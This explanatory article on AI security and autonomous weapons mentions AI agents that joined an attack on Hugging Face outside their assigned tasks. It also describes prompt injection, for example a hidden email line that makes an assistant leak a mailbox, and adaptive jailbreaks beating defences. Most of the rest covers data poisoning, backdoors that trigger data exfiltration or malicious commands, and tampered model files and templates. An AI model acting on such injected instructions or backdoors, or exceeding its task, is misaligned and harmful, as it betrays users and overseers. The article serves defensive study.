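# The security of AI systems against attackers, and the dual-use problem of autonomous weapons

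## Background: how AI systems are built, attacked and turned into weapons

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems against people who want to make them fail, steal them or use them to do harm. It overlaps with ordinary computer security because AI systems are software, and intruders can break into the computers that run them in the usual ways. It also has its own difficulties because modern AI systems learn most of their behavior from patterns in data rather than from rules written by programmers. These difficulties affect spam filters and chatbots, as well as autonomous weapons, which pick out and strike targets without a further human decision.

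### How developers make and run a model

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output. It might turn an email into a verdict of "spam" or "not spam", a photograph into the name of the object it shows, or a question into an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, combines them and passes on a result. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight.

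Training sets the weights. Developers feed the network an example and compare its output with the one they wanted, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over a very large number of examples. Nobody chooses the individual weights. In an image model, the early layers may end up responding to edges and simple shapes and the later ones to whole faces, though no engineer programmed them to. When training ends, what the model has learned is stored in the weights as numbers in a file. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model and alter it.

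*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts models by what they produce. Predictive AI, such as a spam filter or software that recognises vehicles in camera pictures, attaches a label or a number to an input. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces text, images or other content.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a large generative model into six stages. Developers first gather data, much of it from across the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, producing a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. The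 third stage includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples or on feedback that rewards some outputs and penalises others. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests.

In the fourth stage, engineers combine the model with other software to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several of OpenAI's GPT models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The remaining stages are release and later updates.

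A developer's control over a model depends on how it releases the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own computers and take customers' requests over the internet, so they can watch for abuse and close accounts. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall it, and users can run it without being monitored.

A model by itself only produces output. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a memory, a program that runs code, or a robot. The agent then works in a loop until the task is finished. The model produces a next step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, give the example of an agent that monitors a computer network,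 finds something odd in the logs and starts countermeasures, with little or no human involvement. An error that would give a chatbot user a wrong answer, which they may or may not believe, can make an agent delete a file or send a payment.

These steps, and the software and suppliers they rely on, make up the machine-learning pipeline. Vassilev and colleagues point out that for generative AI in particular, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, run it and build applications on it. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most firms start from somebody else's model. A small company that offers a customer-service bot may depend on a model from one supplier, programming libraries from volunteers and chips in a rented data centre, and may have inspected none of them closely. Once in use, the model is one component among sensors,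 databases and ordinary programs. An attacker can look for a way in at any of these points.

### Why learned behaviour is hard to secure

An email spam filter is a small example of the difficulty. Suppose a programmer writes one by hand, with a rule that blocks every message containing the words "free prize". A spammer gets through by writing "fr3e prize". The programmer can find the rule that failed, see why, and add another for the new spelling. The filter may never be very good, but the programmer can trace each failure to a specific place in the code.

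Now suppose the programmer trains a filter on a pile of old mail. In the simplest kind, a linear classifier, training assigns one weight to each word. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Say that training has produced these numbers, with a threshold of 2.5:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| free | +1.5 |
| prize | +2.0 |
| meeting | −1.2 |
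| Tuesday | −0.9 |

A message with "free" and "prize" scores 3.5, and the filter blocks it. The spammer adds "meeting" and "Tuesday" at the bottom, the score drops to 1.4, and the message arrives. "Meeting" has a negative weight because it really did appear mostly in honest mail, so a programmer looking for a mistake will not find one. Setting that weight to zero would raise the score to 2.6 and stop this message, but it would also block honest messages that only the word "meeting" had kept under the threshold, and the spammer could switch to another harmless word. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports that real spammers have misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail.

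This toy filter is readable because each weight belongs to a word. A large neural network has billions of weights, and in general no single one stands for anything a person could name. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models pick up in training "arrive inscrutable to us". David Bau, a computer scientist who worked at Google for a dozen years, compared AI with conventional software in *Scientific American*. He said that when a website falls in Google's search ranking, someone at the company usually has a good idea why, but that nobody has that kind of understanding of the current kind of AI, including the people who build it.

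Repairing a machine-learning model therefore differs from repairing ordinary software. A software company that learns of a bug can normally send out a patch, a small correction that removes the fault without changing the rest of the program. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expect that patches for machine-learning models will often fix a flaw only partly and make the model slower, more expensive or less accurate. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) advises organisations to treat certain weaknesses as "structural risks rather than patchable bugs" and to contain them with monitoring and limits on what the system may do. The difference is one of degree, since some conventional systems have design weaknesses that are just as hard to fix, and the ordinary code around a model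 has ordinary bugs that engineers can fix.

### Compromise and misuse

Attackers can cause harm through AI systems in two ways, and an office assistant can illustrate both. A company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads and sends email for them. An outsider sends an employee a message with a hidden line of text telling the assistant to forward the contents of the mailbox to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the hidden line along with everything else and follows it, leaking the mail. An attack like this, which makes a system act against its owner's wishes, is called a compromise.

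Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a conventional database, where programmers can enforce a separation between commands and data. Data leaks from AI assistants are a practical concern. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot that could have let an attacker extract data.

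In the other case, a customer opens an account with the same assistant and asks it to write malware that will lock a hospital's files until the hospital pays. The assistant produces working code, as its makers designed it to do. Nobody has tampered with it or deceived it about its task, and the victim is a hospital with no connection to the assistant. This is misuse, in which someone with access to a system that works as built uses it to cause harm. The criminal relies on the same coding ability that honest programmers use.

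Compromise and misuse call for different defences. When an outsider tries to compromise an AI assistant, its owner and user both benefit if engineers make it harder to deceive or remove its ability to send email without being asked. In misuse, the user is the attacker, so making the assistant follow its user's instructions more reliably only helps the attacker. Developers therefore train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers, monitor for suspicious patterns and ban accounts.

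Some attacks involve both security and misuse. A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's safeguards, so the user who writes one is attacking the system in order to misuse it. Vassilev and colleagues put such attacks in their own category, "misuse enablement", separate from three older categories of security failure: loss of availability, when legitimate users can no longer use the service; loss of integrity, when the system produces what the attacker wants; and loss of privacy, when confidential information leaks. Theft also connects the two problems, because an outsider who copies a model's weights gains the access needed to misuse it, and the owner can no longer monitor or cut off that use.

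### Where autonomous weapons come in

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The definition excludes cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions. The exact boundary is disputed, but the core idea is enough to show three links with AI security.

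An autonomous weapon is itself an AI system, and an enemy can attack it. Like other AI systems, a weapon that finds its targets by camera typically depends on a model trained on images, the weights produced by that training, and the sensors and software around them. The distinction between compromise and misuse also applies: an enemy who deceives the weapon into striking the wrong thing has compromised it, whereas a government that sends a working weapon against its own citizens is misusing it.

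Civilian AI can also help to build such a weapon. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) list facial recognition, navigation and robotics among the techniques that are inherently dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Hardware can be dual-use too. They mention that the Russian Lancet, a munition that can circle over an area before diving at a target, tracks targets with a Jetson TX2 computing module from the American company Nvidia. Smith and Ingram cite the Jetson line and the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, as typical small devices for running a model outside a data centre.

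The last link is theft. A thief who copies a drone's targeting model or control software can install it in every suitable drone they can buy or build, whereas stealing a drone gains them only that drone. The original owner still has a copy of the software and may not notice the theft. Stolen software can therefore spread a weapon to people who could not have developed it.

### A short history

Research on attacking AI is older than the current generation of models. Vassilev and colleagues trace early work to a 1988 study by Kearns and Li. Biggio and Roli date the start of the field to 2004, with studies of spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues and, soon afterwards, by Lowd and Meek. Both groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message could get it past a linear classifier while keeping it readable. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, where filters that analysed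 words could not find it. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers added random visual noise to defeat that software. By 2006 Barreno and colleagues had divided attacks into those that interfere with training and those that target the finished model, a division researchers still use.

The subject drew much wider attention when it reached image recognition. In 2013 two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, independently found an efficient way to calculate which small changes to an input would make a model get it wrong. In a well-known example from Szegedy's group, a model labels an altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich, though a person still sees a school bus. Many later papers treat this work as the beginning of the field, a view Biggio and Roli call a misconception. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject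 between 2021 and July 2024. Language models brought new kinds of attack, including prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022.

Public warnings from AI researchers about autonomous weapons grew in the same period. On 28 July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) listed more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories, along with over 11,000 other people. The total later passed 34,000. Governments have moved more slowly. UN talks in November 2026 produced only a pledge to hold more talks, aimed at developing new rules within two years, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The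 News International. Around 100 countries had wanted those rules to be legally binding, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

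## Threat models: who attacks a machine-learning system, and with what access

A threat model describes the attacker that a system has to withstand. It specifies the attacker's goal, what they know about the system, what they can access or change (their capability), and the stage at which they act.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) considers attackers who plant misleading pop-ups on pages visited by AI agents that browse the web for a user. The attackers can change the pop-up and the appearance of pages they control, but not the user's task, the agent's weights or prompt, or the defence. They can try an attack on the defended agent for up to ten rounds and read its responses, but they can't see inside the model. In a version that is harder for the attackers, they can't practise on the target and must reuse pages they prepared against a different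 agent. A defence that holds in this version may well fail when attackers have ten tries.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and stage

The NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues, published in March 2025, sorts attacks along these four lines. The simplest is the stage at which the attack takes place. An attacker at the training stage can influence what the model learns through the data, its labels, the training code or the weights. At the deployment stage, the model is finished, and most attackers can only choose its inputs and study its outputs.

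Attackers aim to break a system's availability, integrity or privacy or, for generative models, to enable misuse. They can damage availability without knocking a system offline, by sending it inputs that take unusually long to process. Privacy includes the secrecy of the model itself, so a competitor who works out a model's weights by querying it has carried out a privacy attack, even if no personal data leaks. Enabling misuse covers only getting past safeguards, so someone who does harm with an unrestricted model has not carried out an attack in NIST's sense.

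Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers and connections). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to send inputs and see outputs as any customer can. A grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the strongest possible attacker.

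Definitions of white-box and grey-box access vary. Someone who downloads an open-weight model but never sees its training data would have white-box access according to *SoK*, a survey of attackers who work together (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), but grey-box access under the NIST definition for predictive AI. Attackers can also gain knowledge over time. An outsider who questions a model for long enough may be able to build an imitation of it and search the imitation for weaknesses. Some jailbreaks that researchers developed on open-weight models also work against closed ones, so keeping the weights secret does not limit attackers to black-box methods.

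Capability is separate from knowledge. An engineer may have permission to read the weights but not to change them, while a volunteer who edits an online encyclopedia can change a model's training data and know nothing about the model. Vassilev and colleagues list these kinds of control:

| Control over | What the attacker can do | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add or change some of the examples the model learns from | Both |
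| Labels | Decide what the added examples supposedly show | Predictive |
| Model | Change the weights directly or through a fine-tuning service | Both |
| Source code | Change the training program or a library it relies on | Predictive |
| Inputs | Alter the things that the finished model has to classify | Predictive |
| Queries | Send the model inputs and read its answers | Both |
| Resources | Change documents or web pages that the model will read | Generative |

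A developer who publishes a model's weights chooses to give the third kind of control to anyone who downloads them, including the ability to train away the model's refusals.

Duddu and colleagues describe an attacker by seven characteristics instead of four. The most useful addition is the number of tries the attacker gets. Malware that has to get past a scanner on a particular machine may have one chance, whereas somebody who runs a model on their own computer can experiment without limit. They also distinguish attackers who break the rules of their role from "honest-but-curious" ones, such as a cloud company that runs a customer's model exactly as agreed but draws conclusions from everything it can see.

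### Why a security claim needs a threat model

Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers mostly adopt a defence because it appears to work in tests, and a test covers only the attacks that the testers tried. The claim that a model "resists jailbreaks" therefore has no definite meaning unless we know who tried to jailbreak it and how much they knew about it.

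Testing a defence on a standard collection of harmful prompts measures it against a fixed attacker, because the prompts were written before the defence existed and don't change in response to it. A real attacker can adapt by reading each refusal and revising the next attempt. As *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains, this teaches attackers where the defence works and where it fails. They can even automate the process with a second language model, which needs no access to the target's internals.

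*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences with adaptive attacks, including a program that learned by trial and error which prompts worked. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this program had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. The paper concludes that nobody should regard a defence as robust if it has been tested only on a fixed set of attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* cites similar results, including a study that bypassed all eight of the prompt-injection defences it tested.

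("Adaptive" is a slippery word here. Duddu and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers often use it for an attacker who knows about the defence, while security researchers use it for one who learns from the system's responses. An attacker can be either without being the other.)

Even a proven defense covers only the attacker's goal that the proof addresses. Differential privacy is a way of training a model, usually by adding random noise, so that the result hardly depends on any one person's record. A training method is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in a single record, no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely with one set as with the other. When ε is 0.1, that ratio is at most about 1.11, so an attacker who studies the model learns almost nothing about whether a given person was in the data. But the guarantee protects only the data, and Vassilev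 and colleagues point out that it does not stop an attacker from using the model's answers to copy the model.

The differential privacy guarantee also weakens quickly as ε grows, and developers often choose large values because small ones reduce accuracy. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which by the formula alone would allow a ratio of more than 300 million. The real leakage may be far smaller, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend also measuring it with actual attacks.

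A narrow threat model can still be the right one. A filter that stops only jailbreaks copied from the internet is worth having if most abusers don't try anything else, but its maker shouldn't claim that it protects against people who experiment with new ones.

### One drone and four attackers

Suppose a border agency flies a surveillance drone over a road. A model on board labels each vehicle in the camera image as a car, a lorry, an ambulance or a military vehicle, and alerts an analyst when it finds a military one. The agency bought the training photographs from one company and hired another to write the software that compresses the model to fit the drone's small computer. The table describes four possible attackers.

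| Attacker | Stage | What they can touch | What they know | What they could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Training | The photographs and perhaps their labels | Part of the training data, but probably not the model | Make the model worse in general, or wrong about one type of vehicle |
| Software contractor | Training or installation | The code that trains, compresses or runs the model | Much of the system, perhaps including the weights | Plant hidden behaviour, slow the model down, or copy it |
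| Person on the ground | Deployment | Only the scene in front of the camera | Usually nothing | Hide a vehicle or make it look like another type |
| Insider at the agency | Any | The weights, the settings and the recorded footage | Everything, or nearly | Steal, alter or disable the model, leak footage, or use the drone for private ends |

No single precaution covers all four rows. If the agency inspects the photographs it buys, it may catch a dishonest supplier, but this won't reveal anything about the contractor's code. Testing the model before compression can also miss an attack by the contractor. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the small changes introduced by compression trigger the unwanted behaviour, so the full-size model can pass every test. The agency would have to test the compressed version that flies.

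The person on the ground has the least access. Duddu and colleagues list eight roles in the machine-learning pipeline, from the owner of the raw data to the client who uses the finished service, and this person has none of them; they only appear in the picture. They can't see the analyst's screen, so they get no feedback and can't easily improve an attack by trial and error. But if the insider gives them a copy of the model, they can practise at home for as long as they like, with white-box knowledge and without touching the agency's computers.

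The insider can misuse the system in a way that the NIST categories miss. An employee who uses the drone to follow a former partner's car hasn't deceived or altered the model, and hasn't bypassed its refusals, because a vehicle recogniser has none. The agency needs access rules and audit logs to deal with this.

### Attackers who work together

The data supplier and the person on the ground are both weak when they act alone, but they could combine to carry out a backdoor attack. The supplier's photographs might teach the model to label any vehicle with a certain roof marking as a lorry. The attack works only if the model has learned the marking and someone puts it on a vehicle. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at deployment. In a threat model that treats the two people separately,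 each would look like a minor danger.

Duddu and colleagues systematically study collusion between attackers, which they define as explicit coordination in which the outcome of one attack improves another. Attackers have commercial reasons to collude. Someone looking for an input that fools a model may send it thousands of queries and discard most of the answers. Another attacker who wants to copy the model can use those answers, so the first can sell them, or the two can split the cost of the queries.

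Their survey found 28 papers on collusion between an attacker at the training stage and another at deployment. In several of them, poisoned data makes the model memorise more of its training set, which helps a later attacker work out whose records the set contained. These papers mostly report that one attack strengthens another, a weaker result than in the backdoor case, where neither attacker can succeed alone.

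The team's own experiments give less support to collusion across stages. In the only experiment that tested it, the first attacker poisoned an image classifier and the second tried to copy it by querying it. As the researchers had predicted, the poisoning hindered the copying. On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, a copy made with 25,000 queries agreed with the unpoisoned original on about 67% of test images. At the lowest poisoning rate tested, agreement fell to about 40%.

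The clearest positive result came from two attackers who both acted at deployment, with black-box access. One made copies of a face-image classifier, and the other used the copies to guess the make-up of the original's training data, for example whether a particular group made up 45% or 55% of it. The guesses were right 45.5% to 70% of the time without the copies, where chance would give 50%, and 88% to 99% of the time with them. The baseline figures varied a good deal between runs, but not enough to explain the gain. One person with the same access could have carried out both steps, so the experiment shows that the attacks combine well but doesn't show that they need two attackers. In another set of tests, the first attacker had full access to the model, and so was not a weak attacker.

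The attacker may also be an AI agent that nobody told to attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

### What taxonomies leave out

A taxonomy lists what attackers could do without estimating how likely they are to do it, as Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge. They describe their categories as a starting point and not a complete list, and they deliberately leave aside how an organisation should act on them. They also don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use.

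The NIST categories also leave out conventional break-ins, a serious gap for anyone who uses them as a defence plan. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, argue that intruders with access to a computer can often attack its AI component more easily by ordinary means than with the mathematical methods common in the research literature. They add that academic attacks may fail under real conditions. An agency that followed the NIST categories could spend heavily on protection against subtle changes to images and still leave a default password on the server that stores the model.

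A longer list of attacks may help a team notice one it had overlooked, but it doesn't show which to worry about first. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that existing catalogues, including NIST's, each cover only part of the field. Their own has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. In their comparison of frameworks, it is the only one with full marks on all seven criteria, but Cisco sells security products and has an interest in that result.

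That judgement depends on facts about the attackers, such as what they stand to gain from an attack, what resources it takes and whether they have an easier way to get the same result. Someone who wants to hide a lorry from the drone could try to compute a pattern that confuses the model, but it may be easier to park under a tree. Vassilev and colleagues defend testing on related grounds, arguing that it can't rule out every attack but can close off enough of them to make the rest harder than an attacker is able or willing to attempt.

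## Poisoned training data and tampered components

In a poisoning attack, someone plants data in a model's training set so that the finished model misbehaves. The attacker can do this without breaking into the developer's computers, because developers collect training text from the web, where anyone can publish, and often download or buy the smaller datasets they use for fine-tuning.

Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. If an attacker mislabels enough training photographs, the classifier makes more mistakes on every kind of photograph. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoor attacks, which leave the model accurate on ordinary inputs and change its behaviour only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a sentence, a writing style or a visual pattern, such as the roof marking in the drone example.

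General damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained with and without corrupted text. They used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word in clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data, the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

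Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For a given model, a fixed amount of poison therefore does less harm when the developer adds clean data. Developers also have a fair chance of noticing this sort of damage because they measure general performance throughout training. Adding clean data doesn't weaken a backdoor in the same way, and developers are less likely to notice one by measuring general performance.

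### Why a model can learn a trigger without getting worse

The toy spam filter from the background section shows how this happens. Suppose a spammer slips twenty messages into the old mail that the programmer uses for training. Each is labeled "not spam" and contains the words "free" and "prize" along with an invented word, "zorvex". The training algorithm has to reduce the error on these messages. It can do so by giving "zorvex" a weight of −3.0, which leaves the scores of all other training messages unchanged because none of them contains the word. Lowering the weights of "free" and "prize" instead would make the filter let through thousands of real spam messages in the training set. A later message with all three words scores 0.5, well under the threshold of 2.5, so the filter lets it through.

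A neural network is far more complicated, but the same logic applies. Every training example with the trigger trains the network to produce the attacker's behaviour, and no other example counteracts this.

Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. Testers can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted backdoors in small add-ons for language models and found that accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% no matter how many poisoned examples the training data contained.

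### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to describe poison in pretraining data as a percentage of the training set, such as 0.1%. Larger models therefore looked safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Their training sets contained 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to create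 a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200.

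The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest training set was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training set for the 600-million-parameter model, a share about 22 times larger, and the backdoor worked about equally well. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest set, the attacker would have had to plant roughly 155,000 such documents.

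The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when the requests included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked.

The largest model tested was far smaller than leading systems, and writing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor could do. The pretraining experiments also stopped before the safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training might have removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

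A year later Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and put their models through the full training process. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could easily appear in a user's own request. With this trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. Another trigger, a rare string of symbols hidden in other material, reached only 10.5% on the largest model.

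Backdoors can therefore survive later training, but this attack used about 500,000 documents. When the team used only 2,500, the rare string set off the command on just 1.4% of prompts, though they tested this in a single training run. They didn't try the smaller number with the file-path trigger, which might need fewer documents than the rare string. The evidence so far doesn't show that a few hundred documents can plant a harmful action in a finished agent.

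The number of poisoned examples required evidently depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make an agent add a hidden tool call to its work. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

An attacker also has to get documents into the training set. An older experiment, cited in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), showed that about $60 was enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of web images. For text, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who posts comments on web pages. Only 3.4% of the sampled pages had comment sections. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the usual cleaning. Multiplying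 the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which a program could do far more easily than a person.

### Three ways into an agent's training

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied companies that fine-tune an existing model into an agent. They tested three points where an attacker could interfere, using simulated customer-service and web-browsing tasks. In each case the backdoor made the agent send a user's private information to an outside server. The table shows how often the agent did so when the trigger was present.

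| Point of entry | What the attacker does | Customer service | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Supplies some of the examples | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples | 99.1% with 454 |
| Base model | Releases a backdoored model, which the company fine-tunes on clean data | Over 90% | 100% |
| Training environment | Hides instructions in a tool or web page that the company uses to produce examples | 100% | 92% |

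In the customer-service tests, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave the backdoor a success rate of about 1%, and 100 gave it a success rate of 97.1%. The base-model attack involved poisoning a quarter to a half of the original fine-tuning data. An attacker who publishes their own model could do this because they control all of its training data.

A less obvious attack works through the environment, so the attacker never touches the dataset. Companies often let a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks and train a cheaper model on the recordings. If the teacher visits a page with hidden instructions and follows them, its mistake becomes a training example. Models that weren't trained on the poisoned recordings still followed the same instructions in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks, so the poisoning made an existing weakness much worse.

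In the environment attack, fine-tuning raised the share of customer-service tasks that the agent completed from 22.6% to 43.8%, because most of the examples were useful. A company that measured only task performance would therefore have seen an improvement. For the largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, poisoning 5% of the fine-tuning data gave an attack success rate of 99.7%.

### Tampered files, templates and extensions

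An attacker can also tamper with other things that developers download, such as model files. Some file formats for models can contain program code as well as weights, and the code may run as soon as someone loads the model. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) found a file on Hugging Face that gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it. The file was disguised as a model of about 300 megabytes but was only 10.2 kilobytes, and it was downloaded 108 times in three days.

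Most scanners inspect a file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. *ShadowPickle* (2026) attributes the failures of two popular scanners to gaps in these lists. Ali and Case's tool instead runs each model and records what it does to the computer. Among 145,000 models from three sites, they found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41, but this comparison favours Ali and Case's tool because it had picked them out. In a separate check of 10,000 models, manual inspection of everything the other scanners flagged confirmed eight as malicious, of which their tool had caught five.

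Neither kind of scanner is built to find a backdoor in the weights. Such a backdoor is stored as numbers, like the rest of the model's weights, and makes no suspicious requests to the computer when the model loads. Some newer formats remove the danger of hidden code by storing only numbers, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) points out that a model that is safe to load can still be malicious to run. An attacker doesn't necessarily need to poison any data to create such a model. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) inserted backdoors by changing a small number of weights in finished models.

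Attackers can also tamper with a model's chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. Open-weight models often include the template in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) left the weights unchanged but altered templates to insert a hidden instruction whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Across 18 models, the phrase reduced accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average, and Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) split an attack between a script and a settings file, each of which looked harmless alone.

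Developers also install extensions that make training run faster on particular chips. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built a malicious extension that recognises a poisoned image by an invisible mark and feeds it back into training 200 times, each time with five times the normal influence, so that it counts for about as much as a thousand ordinary images. A single poisoned image produced a backdoor with a success rate above 97%.

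### What each defence can catch

A company can keep provenance records of where a dataset or model came from and who has handled it since. It can then refuse anonymous sources, and if a supplier turns out to be dishonest, it can find every model that used the supplier's data. But the company can't tell from these records whether a named source is honest, and a web crawl has too many sources to vet. A company can check a template by comparing its copy with the original publisher's. Fogel and colleagues found that this exposes added instructions, but many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so the check would also produce many false alarms.

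Digital signatures let a recipient confirm that a file hasn't changed since the signer approved it. They would expose the change if someone altered a model's weights and passed it on under the original developer's name. Signatures don't help if the model was already poisoned when the developer signed it, and they don't protect unsigned files. Arif and colleagues note that signing usually covers weights and programs but leaves out scripts and settings. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a signature on a malicious extension proves which package the developer installed, but not what the package does to the model.

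Filtering removes suspicious examples before training, and it works best on text that looks odd. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting eliminated gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated the attacker's rule as if it were technical documentation. A filter also has to be nearly perfect, because if an attacker plants 25,000 poisoned documents, removing 99% of them still leaves 250.

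Filters did badly on agents' training data too. Boisvert and colleagues tried four AI models designed to detect harmful content, and none caught more than 7.8% of the examples the attacker supplied directly. Sending data to a server can be a normal part of an agent's job, so a single step often shows little sign of an attack. One of the four models caught 69.3% of the poisoned web recordings from the environment attack, with no false alarms. But it missed more than 370, and 225 poisoned examples had been enough to produce some effect in the earlier web tests.

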